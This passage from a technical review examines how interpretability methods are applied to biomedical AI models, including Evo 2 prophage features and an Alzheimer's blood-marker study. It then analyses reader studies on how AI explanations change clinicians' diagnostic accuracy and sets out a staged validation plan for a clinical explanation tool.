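A second modality provides a more demanding check. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) compares features from models of tissue images with cell types identified from gene activity. A pathologist who labels a feature "immune cells" relies on the same image that produced the feature, whereas gene activity is a separate measurement that could show that the label is wrong. However, a match still only links the feature to a cell type that biologists already knew.

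A feature may also detect something less reliably than its name implies. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, worked with Arc to train a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2, a large model of DNA. One feature, number 19746, seemed to detect prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) then tested it in *LAMBDA* on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small classifier trained on Evo 2's internal numbers scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool scored 0.11 higher than the classifier.

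Lindsey and colleagues also found 305 regions that at least two DNA models marked as prophages but that the reference annotations didn't include. They reviewed the regions by hand and judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak signal, were other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. The 22 are still candidates, because the reviewers judged them from the genes they contain. A biologist could test one by growing the bacterium under stress and checking whether it releases virus particles.

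### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* applied a sparse autoencoder to Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, to look for new biomarkers. Pleiades analyzes DNA fragments in the blood, using both their sequence and their methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades separates people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it.

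Goodfire first found that the model's internal numbers contained information about both methylation and the length of each fragment, but this didn't show which of them the classifier used. Goodfire then used attributions over the autoencoder's features to trace most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, so the result was surprising and gave a clear hypothesis.

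To test it without Pleiades, the researchers computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 candidates. They had training data from only 81 people. They repeated their selection on 100 random resamples of these people and kept the 11 measures chosen at least 90 times. Resampling shows whether a result depends on a few individuals, but it can't rule out a coincidence in the whole group, because every resample comes from the same 81 people.

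Goodfire tested its classifiers on independent data from 25 people in another study. A simple classifier using the 11 measures had an AUROC of 0.78, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.95. A classifier using methylation alone scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. The two intervals overlap so much that the claim that fragment length generalises better is still tentative. On data from people with Parkinson's disease, the classifier using the 11 measures scored 0.51, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's. The result could also mean that the classifier doesn't work on samples processed by that study. Checking this would require samples from people with Alzheimer's that were processed the same way.

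Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect either the disease or how the samples were collected, and that nobody has yet done the experiment to find out which. It presents the work as a way to choose which hypotheses to test, and the work is a good example of that.

### The model and nature

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can lead researchers to a false conclusion about nature. The model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma did use asthma to lower its estimates, but asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

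Experiments on the inside of a model don't remove this problem, although their language can suggest that they do. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity* reports that strengthening certain features "steered" immune cells of one type towards another, but these were cells represented in the model. The result is evidence that those features affect the model's output. A biologist would have to change the corresponding genes in living cells to learn whether those cells also shift towards the other type. *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* likewise traces causal links between a model's features, not between genes in a cell.

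Attributions are also unreliable when inputs rise and fall together. Suppose genes A and B always have the same activity in the training data. Three models could then make identical predictions:

score = 2A

score = A + B

score = 2B

Shapley values that vary one gene at a time may give all the credit to gene A in one model, half to each gene in another, and all of it to gene B in a third. Which model training produces may depend on its random starting point. Each attribution is correct for its own model, but a researcher who reports that A matters and B doesn't is reporting a chance result of training. She should give A and B one shared score, retrain the model several times to see whether the credit moves, and then switch off each gene separately in cells.

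In multimodal models, correlated inputs often come from different modalities. Fast-growing tumours look different under the microscope and also have different gene activity, so a 70% share for the slide doesn't show that tissue structure matters more than genes. The same problem applies to Pleiades, because fragment length partly reflects how the DNA is packaged and marked. The nine features may work partly because they reflect the same biology as methylation.

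### Searching thousands of features

For almost any outcome, a researcher with 12,000 features will find some that seem to predict it. Suppose 20 of them are really related to survival. She tests all 12,000 and counts a feature as a discovery if p < 0.05, meaning that an unrelated feature would give a result this strong less than 5% of the time. If the test detects 80% of the related features, she finds 16. But 5% of the other 11,980 also pass, which adds 599 false discoveries. Only 16 of her 615 discoveries, or 2.6%, are real.

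She has several ways to reduce the false ones. The figures for stricter thresholds depend on how strong the real effects are, so those in the last two rows are only plausible guesses:

| Procedure | Real features found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 16 | 599 |
| p < 0.05, then again in new patients, in the same direction | 13 | 15 |
| Limit the false discovery rate to 10% | 9 | 1 |
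| p < 0.05 ÷ 12,000 (Bonferroni correction) | 5 | Almost none |

The false discovery rate is the expected share of discoveries that are false. The usual way to limit it, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i ÷ m) × q

where i is its position in the order, m is the number of tests and q is the chosen limit. Everything up to that point counts as a discovery. With 12,000 tests and a limit of 10%, the tenth-smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.00008.

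The count of tests has to include everything the researcher tried. If she looked at four layers of the model and three outcomes, she made 144,000 comparisons, even if her paper mentions only one of each. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring* notes that a model with more features has more chances to match a cell type, so it sorts every model's features into the same number of groups before scoring them.

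None of these corrections removes a batch effect. In the earlier example, a feature that detects the first hospital's darker stain would have a tiny p-value and pass every row of the table, including the second if the new patients came from the same two hospitals.

### What a paper should report

Readers often can't check even the basics of a study. Muneer and colleagues assessed 111 full articles on multimodal cancer models and excluded 57, either because the articles left out essential details of the data, the validation or how the modalities were combined, or because they hardly combined the modalities.

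A paper that uses an explanation as evidence should let another group repeat the explanation as well as the prediction. It should report:

- **The data.** Which patients had which modalities, where each batch came from, and whether the result holds within each batch.
- **The method.** The exact version of the model, the explanation method and its settings, what replaced any missing input, and the code.
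- **What the autoencoder was trained on.** In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, the model had already been trained to predict how well small antibodies withstand heat, and the paper rightly notes that its features aren't independent of that training.
- **Controls.** How the explanation did in tests against the model, and what the same analysis finds in an untrained model. In *LAMBDA*, simple classifiers built on untrained networks could already partly tell viral from bacterial DNA, with scores as high as 0.583.
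- **Repeats.** Whether the result survives retraining the model and the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large language model only about 30% of the features recurred.
- **The search.** How many features, layers and outcomes the researchers examined, how they corrected for this, and when they fixed the hypothesis.
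- **The kind of support for each claim.** Whether it rests on the model's behaviour, a match with known biology, independent data or an experiment.

The paper should also report the hypotheses that failed and the success rate of a comparison group chosen without the explanation. Finding two promising antibiotics among 283 tested compounds is a much lower success rate than finding two among ten, and readers need the comparison group to tell whether the explanations improved the success rate.

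## Measuring what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A research group can judge explanations by how many of the hypotheses they suggest turn out to be true, but a clinic has to judge them by the decisions doctors make with them. Tests on the model can't measure how explanations affect those decisions. A doctor may not be able to interpret a faithful heatmap in the few minutes she has, and an unfaithful written explanation may still persuade her to accept a correct answer.

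### The basic experiment

Researchers randomly assign clinicians to three groups that assess the same patients. One group sees the AI's advice with an explanation, one sees the same advice without the explanation, and one works without AI. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of the explanation, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the advice. If researchers compared only the first and third groups, they couldn't tell whether any benefit came from the explanation or the advice.

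The patients must include some for whom the AI is wrong, and the researchers should analyse these cases separately. In the earlier pneumonia example, the explanation made a doctor more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. An explanation that helped her judge the advice would lead her to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects from overall accuracy, because if the AI is usually better than the doctors, an explanation that only makes them more willing to accept its answers will also tend to raise their accuracy.

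Researchers also need to record each clinician's answer before she sees the advice. If her final answer matches the AI's, she may have relied on it or reached that answer herself. Knowing her first answer lets researchers count how often she switched to the AI's answer and how often switching made her answer better or worse. They should also record her confidence in each answer, because a doctor who is wrong but unsure may order another test. They should record the time she takes as well, since an explanation that prevents one error in a hundred may not be worth an extra minute per patient.

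### Four kinds of advice about skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran a large version of this experiment with photographs of skin in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. DHInsights' trade report on the journal version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures.

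The researchers asked 623 lay people to judge whether moles in photographs were harmless or melanomas. The AI was right about exactly 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw. The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 9.5 of the 12 on average.

Each participant saw the AI's prediction with one of four additions: its confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar cases, or a written explanation. Some participants answered alone and then again with the AI's advice, while others had the advice from the start. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for those who first answered alone, because only they gave answers both with and without the advice.

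| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all cases | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

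Among lay people, every display that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and none of these displays helped people tell good advice from bad. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. The difference between their effect with right and wrong advice was 11.3 points larger than for the prediction alone (p = 0.032), but neither the extra gain with right advice nor the extra loss with wrong advice was statistically significant by itself. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the exact size of either effect than for the claim that written explanations made lay people follow the AI more.

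The way the researchers produced the text probably made it more persuasive. After one model made the diagnosis, they gave the diagnosis to a second model, GPT-4V, and asked it to explain why, listing only criteria it was certain of. The text therefore supported the first model's answer, right or wrong, with little room for doubt, and contained no information about how that model had reached its answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

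An explanation could mislead even when it was accurate. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." That can also be true of harmless moles. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones. A careful lay reader could compare such a sentence with the photograph, find it roughly accurate, and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

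Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 to 12 points more from written explanations than from the other two kinds. When the AI was wrong, their confidence was less closely related to their accuracy if they had read a written explanation.

### When a persuasive explanation pays

A hospital can use the separate effects to estimate what would happen with an AI of different accuracy. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If the effects on lay people stayed fixed, the overall change in accuracy would be:

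written explanation = 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

prediction only = 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

The two are equal when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.58, so the written explanation would do better only if the AI were right in more than about 58% of cases.

| Cases in which the AI is right | Change with written explanation | Change with prediction only |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −7.3 | −5.3 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 80% | +6.5 | +4.0 |

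When the AI is 60% accurate, people do slightly better with the written explanation than with the prediction alone, but they would do better still without the AI. The written explanation improves on having no AI only when accuracy is above about 61%, and the prediction alone does so only above about 63%. By this measure, whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth using, people do better with the written explanation, which is the more persuasive display.

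That conclusion depends on counting all errors equally. The AI's advice improved lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points for harmless moles but by only 0.5 for melanomas, so most of the benefit came from avoiding false alarms. Suppose each error caused by wrong advice does four times as much harm as preventing an error does good. With an AI right in 10 of 12 cases, the written explanation would add 4.8 × 10/12 = 4.0 points of benefit and 4 × 6.5 × 2/12 = 4.3 points of harm, so showing the prediction alone would be better.

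An AI can also be accurate on average but do badly for a particular group. If an AI were right about 85% of all moles but only 40% of irregular ones, the written explanation would leave people with irregular moles worse off, as the first row of the table shows.

The threshold of 58% is only a rough guide because neither of the two differences it is based on was significant. The effects probably wouldn't stay fixed either, since people who often see the AI make mistakes may stop following it, and the photographs an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of physicians, in which a tool that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

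### Whether physicians resisted bad advice

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians, unlike lay people, could resist the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points, whichever display they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes physicians' expertise as a firewall.

The physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, while lay people, who had just two options, were right 69.7% of the time. An invented example shows how much this matters. A lay person and a physician each judge 100 cases in which the AI is wrong:

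| | Lay person | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 70 | 10 |
| Switches from the right answer to the AI's wrong one | 20 | 1 |
| Switches from another wrong answer to the AI's wrong one | Impossible with two options | 40 |
| Right after seeing the advice | 50 | 9 |

The physician adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis 41 times, twice as often as the lay person. She looks far more resistant when measured by accuracy, because hers fell by one point and the lay person's by 20. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another doesn't lower accuracy, but it may matter to patients, because the new diagnosis could lead to a more harmful treatment.

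To find out whether the real physicians resisted the AI, researchers would have to count how often they switched to its wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues collected both answers, so their data could show this, but their measure of deference does not. It classes a participant as deferential if she was right only on cases where the AI was right, so a physician who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and typed a different wrong one would count as deferring to it.

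The same problem affects their finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5% among lay people). Anyone who correctly diagnosed even one case that the AI got wrong counts as non-deferential. Better diagnosticians are more likely to do that, so the definition alone would produce some of the difference. The finding may still be true, and if so it is important, because the people who most need help would be the easiest to mislead.

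The medical students had the same task as the physicians. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease than among the rest. More knowledgeable people seem more likely to reach the right answer when the AI is wrong, but it isn't clear that they find the explanations less persuasive. Columbia DBMI claims that resilience rose directly with clinical experience, but the pattern in the preprint is uneven. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years were not detectably different.

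Accounts of the study also differ on whether explanations made physicians less accurate. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News), reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of their first diagnosis, where accuracy rose 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation. But DHInsights correctly notes that the difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. When the researchers counted a correct answer among any of the three diagnoses, the heatmap had the largest gain. On the fairest reading, none of the explanations clearly improved physicians' accuracy beyond what the prediction did, and the study was too small to show whether they reduced it.

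Written explanations increased physicians' confidence by 3.5 points, more than any other display. Confidence also correlated more strongly with accuracy when physicians had written explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues present this as better calibration, but a correlation of 0.49 with their p-value of 0.010 implies only about 26 data points, so it probably compares one physician with another. It would then show that the more accurate physicians were more confident, not that each physician knew which of her own answers to doubt.

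The large gains for physicians also depended on how the researchers chose the photographs. In testing, the AI's balanced accuracy on the study's four main conditions was only 47.8%. The researchers selected images so that the AI participants saw would be right about 79% of the time. That is a reasonable way to study how people respond to a good AI, but a clinic that installed this model shouldn't expect a gain of 20 points.

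### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A second large experiment seems to favour written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of experience and typed their diagnoses as free text.

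A control group worked without AI. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4, one as a short answer, one as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and one as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. "Followed" in the table means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
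|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first listed | +2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step group did 12.2 points better than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points better than the short-answer group (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think this is because the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors.

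Their figures support that explanation only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list followed wrong advice far more often, perhaps because five options looked like a complete set. Radiologists followed wrong, badly explained diagnoses about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) and with the short answer (30.6%). When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, they followed it 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the short answer. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, bad reasoning would probably have led some of them to reject the diagnosis. These percentages come from few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 patients in the step-by-step format and five in the short one.

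A more basic problem is that the groups received different advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, so it was right about 16 patients instead of 15. If radiologists were right 90% of the time with correct advice and always wrong with incorrect advice, the extra correct diagnosis would account for 0.9 × 1/20, or 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The real effect was probably smaller, because radiologists can diagnose some patients correctly despite wrong advice, but it was large enough to make the comparison doubtful.

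Spitzer and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group, with about 1.7 times the odds of a right answer. They also looked only at patients for whom the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In this matched subset, no significant effect of the reasoning remained. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% without AI. (For the short-answer group, the paper gives both 89.6% and 77.6%.)

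They reply, fairly, that matching the cases removes exactly the ones where the AI's support made the most difference. Accuracy was also already near 95%, which left little room for the reasoning to help. The study therefore lacks a clean estimate of what the reasoning added, but the subset doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

The short answers averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, so the study mostly compares a short explanation with a long one. At four words a second, the long one takes about half a minute more to read, which would add half an hour to a day of 60 scans.

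GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, including those who used it, so a radiologist who accepted all its advice would improve her score. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the radiologists also rejected more of the wrong advice.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. For physicians in the skin study, the effect of adding a written explanation to the prediction could have been anywhere from −20.7 to +4.4 points. For radiologists, the effect of step-by-step reasoning compared with the short answer could have been anywhere from +0.3 to +14.2 points. A benefit of two points, for example, would fit both ranges, though the studies measured different tasks and their effects need not be equal.

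The participants also differed. The radiologists were working in their own field and could compare the reasoning with what they knew, whereas the primary care physicians were diagnosing skin diseases from photographs and were usually wrong without help. Expertise within radiology seems to have mattered less. Among specialists diagnosing patients in their own subspecialty, Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning still produced the largest gain over no AI, at 13.0 points, compared with 7.9 for the short answer.

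The radiologists also had more information to check the explanations against. Their cases came with a written history, so they could compare it with an explanation that mentioned, for example, several years of blindness in one eye. The physicians in the skin study had only the photograph, whereas in normal practice, as Xu and colleagues point out, a doctor would also examine the patient and ask about her history.

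In the skin study, GPT-4V had to defend another model's diagnosis in a few short points, whereas in the radiology study GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis at length, so readers could in principle have taken weak reasoning as a warning. But in the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the diagnosis comes before the reasons, so GPT-4 can't have used those reasons to reach it.

The difference in GPT-4's accuracy is probably the most important reason for caution about the radiology result. A further experiment could remove that difference by giving all the radiologists the same step-by-step answers, but with everything except the diagnosis deleted for half of them. Any difference between the groups would then come from the reasoning. The skin study already kept the advice the same across its displays, so it is the better guide to what an explanation adds, even though its physician groups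 were small.

### Dermatologists and other specialists

Two related studies tested explanations on dermatologists, who know more about skin disease than anyone in the study by Xu and colleagues. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) describes a system that explains its diagnosis in text and marks the relevant regions of the image. The dermatologists became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than they trusted ordinary AI. Xu and colleagues cite this study as agreeing with their own finding that different kinds of AI support made no significant difference to accuracy. If so, trust rose without a measured benefit to the dermatologists' decisions.

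The follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a benefit. The 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The same dermatologists worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between two groups can't explain the result, and a small effect is easier to detect. But if everyone works with the plain predictions first, practice can look like a benefit of the explanations. Researchers can avoid this by giving half the participants the explanations first and using different images in each phase. They would also need to analyse cases where the AI was right separately from cases where it was wrong, because an overall gain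 of 2.8 points could come from better judgement or from following a good AI more often.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested physicians outside their specialty. Each reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, either with or without marks on the film showing where the condition could be seen. The researchers also varied whether they told the physicians that the advice came from an AI or from a radiologist, to check whether people respond to the explanation or to its supposed source. The marks helped when the advice was correct. This doesn't settle whether marking the film is a good idea, since the lay people in the skin study also benefited from explanations of correct advice but were worse off overall whenever the AI was wrong.

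| Study | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, moles | 623 lay people | Same prediction with no explanation, a heatmap, similar cases or text | Text helped most when the AI was right and harmed most when it was wrong |
| Xu and colleagues, skin diseases | 153 primary care physicians | Same | All displays helped; text had the smallest gain in first diagnoses, but not significantly |
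| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Short answer, five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning did best, but its diagnoses were also more accurate |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* | Dermatologists | AI with and without text and marked regions | Confidence and trust rose |
| Chanda and colleagues | 76 dermatologists | AI with and without explanations, same people | Accuracy rose by 2.8 points; 20 people got worse |
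| *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* | Physicians outside their specialty | Advice with and without marks on the film | Explanations helped when the advice was correct |

The best evidence in the table for explanations is that they can make specialists a few points more accurate. The results for lay people are a strong reason not to give patients a display that has only been tested on doctors. For physicians outside their specialty, who may be the most likely to want such a tool, the evidence is weakest on how they respond to wrong advice, which is also where it matters most.

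### Who answers first

Software can show the AI's advice immediately or wait until the doctor has entered her own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend waiting, and describe their results as clear evidence for doing so. They conclude that people defer more to the AI when they see its advice first.

The results are suggestive at best. Participants who saw the AI first were more accurate in the first round, as expected, because the others had no help yet. By the end of the second round, the order made no significant difference to the accuracy of lay people or physicians. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant for any display. Among physicians with written explanations, the share was 19.0 points higher. Adjusting for differences between participants reduced this to 12.1 points, which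 was not significant (p = 0.150). Columbia DBMI nevertheless reports that physicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI first.

Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research with a contrary finding, that diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. Both findings could be true, because doctors who haven't yet made up their minds are easier to influence. Early advice should therefore help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong. The best time to show it would then depend on how often the AI is right and how serious its errors are, as with persuasive explanations.

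When a doctor should see the AI's output depends partly on what the hospital wants from the system. A radiologist who uses it as a second reader needs to form her own opinion first, or there will be only one independent reading of the film. If the system is meant to suggest rare diseases that a family doctor might not think of, it may be more useful before she has settled on a diagnosis. Asking doctors to type a provisional diagnosis first takes extra time, but it records what they thought before they saw the AI's output. Without that record, a hospital can count how often its doctors agree with the system, but not how often the system changed their minds.

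## Validating an explanation tool for clinical use

A reader study shows how doctors use an explanation under test conditions. Before relying on the tool, a hospital also needs to know whether the explanation is faithful, whether it remains faithful for the hospital's own patients, and what happens after the developer changes the model. Published studies seldom answer these questions.

### What published studies have tested

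Three reviews from 2026 examined how researchers had checked their explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba et al., 2026) covered 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Only 16 used an explanation method, and none comprehensively tested its explanations with clinicians. Most of the 169 models detected disease that patients already had, and explanations of such models often pointed to creatinine, which doctors measure in blood to diagnose the disease. A kidney specialist would approve of that explanation, but she would expect creatinine to matter in almost any working model.

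Dental researchers involved clinicians more often. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians or other experts had reviewed the explanations in 28 of 61 studies, and that 16 studies included some kind of reader study. But only one study measured trust, and none tested faithfulness. In 56 studies, researchers checked, mostly by eye, whether the explanation pointed to a sensible part of the anatomy.

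The largest review, by Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, covered 371 studies. About half (193) reported some validation of their explanations. Of these, 104 relied mainly on experts or users, who typically judged only whether the explanation looked reasonable. Another 10 relied on numerical measures, but most of those measures applied to the model's predictions, not its explanations.

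Imaging researchers often show explanations to clinicians, but usually to ask whether the explanations are plausible, not to test whether they are faithful to the model.

Few studies tested their models on outside data either. Two of the dental studies and 21 of the kidney studies did. Products already on sale may be little better tested. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI devices authorised by the FDA, the US regulator. It found prospective testing for only 33 of 717 radiology devices.

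### A staged plan for the pneumonia system

Suppose the pneumonia system's screen shows its score, a heatmap over the X-ray and one sentence, such as "With a clear film, the score would fall from 0.70 to 0.15." Software produces the sentence by running the model again with a clear film from a similar patient. The plan below starts with the tests that need the fewest resources, so that a bad tool fails before it takes up doctors' time or reaches patients. A criterion is "established" if device law, a published guideline or ordinary research practice already supports it, and "proposed" if it is a suggestion for this example and another team could reasonably choose a different one.

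| Stage | Evidence | Accept if | Stop if | Status of the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use | One page naming the user, patients, task, decision and what the explanation claims | Doctors and developers who read it separately describe the same use | Nobody can name a decision that the explanation should improve | Written intended use established; agreement test proposed |
| 2. Technical tests | Film swaps, weight randomisation, deletion tests and reruns on 300 new patients | Blurring the marked squares lowers the score at least twice as much as blurring random ones; the sentence is within 0.05 of a rerun with a different clear film for 95% of patients | Swapping films rarely changes the answer | Types of test established in research; thresholds proposed |
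| 3. Other hospitals and groups | The same tests at two or more other hospitals, with results by patient group | The tool passes at each hospital separately | It fails in a group that the hospital can't exclude from use | External and subgroup testing established; separate passes proposed |
| 4. Reader study | Doctors see the same predictions with or without the explanation | The 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of 10 points or more in following wrong advice, and total errors fall | Doctors clearly follow more wrong advice | Comparison and statistics established; 10-point limit proposed |
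| 5. Silent trial | The tool runs on 3,000 consecutive patients, unseen by their doctors | No explanation belongs to the wrong patient or describes a missing film; accuracy is within 3 points of stage 3 | The team can't find and fix the cause of a mismatch | Silent running is common practice; limits proposed |
| 6. Prospective trial | Randomly chosen doctors get the explanation while treating patients | An outcome registered in advance improves, and missed pneumonias don't rise | An independent committee finds harm | Registration and safety oversight established; choice of outcomes proposed |
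| 7. Monitoring | Repeat tests after every change and monthly counts of accepted and rejected advice | Results stay within limits set before release | An update fails, in which case the hospital restores the old version | Monitoring established; limits and triggers proposed |

The intended use might read:

> This explanation is for emergency doctors assessing adults with suspected pneumonia who have both a chest X-ray and a clinical note. It shows how far the system's answer depends on the X-ray, to help the doctor decide whether to accept that answer. It does not outline the disease or recommend treatment.

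This wording determines the later tests. Because the claim is about how far the answer depends on the film, the team has to change the film and rerun the model. A claim about where the disease is would require comparing the heatmap with radiologists' outlines instead.

Developers and doctors should both agree to the wording because they often want different things from an explanation. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study in which 112 developers and clinicians worked on designs together. The developers cared most about interpreting the model, while the clinicians cared most about whether its output was clinically plausible and fitted the individual patient. A team that asked only the clinicians might choose the most convincing display.

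Technical tests come before reader studies with doctors, because those studies can't fix an unfaithful explanation. If swapping the film rarely changes the system's answers, the fault is in the model, which barely uses the film. A good explanation would reveal this, but the hospital would still have a system that provides little information beyond the note.

The team should test the explanation as well as the accuracy at other hospitals. Suleiman and colleagues report two kidney models whose performance fell when tested elsewhere, one from an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.85 and the other from 0.903 to 0.851 on a similar measure. An explanation can fail even when accuracy holds because, as Al-Hammad and colleagues point out, a model may rely on different features in a new setting. For the pneumonia system, the test groups should include patients whose X-ray and note disagree, and patients too ill to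 stand for the X-ray.

A system can pass by luck when it is tested on a small group of patients. If it is right for 45 of 50 patients in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. If it is right for 360 of 400, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. When a group is too small to test properly, the statement of intended use should include that limitation.

### How many doctors the reader study needs

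Suppose doctors follow 30% of the system's wrong answers when they see only its prediction. (Radiologists who saw short answers from GPT-4 in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did so at about this rate.) The team wants to know if the explanation raises this to 45%. For a comparison between two groups, the usual formula for the number of readings in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

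Here p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.45. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 160

Each group therefore needs 160 readings in which the advice is wrong. Readings with right advice don't count towards this total.

The formula assumes every reading is independent, but a doctor who trusts the system will tend to follow it repeatedly. Ten of her readings therefore contain less information than one reading from each of ten doctors. The team corrects for this by multiplying the required number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice readings per doctor and ρ is the correlation between readings by the same doctor. With ten readings each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs 304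 readings, which takes 31 doctors, or 62 in total for both groups.

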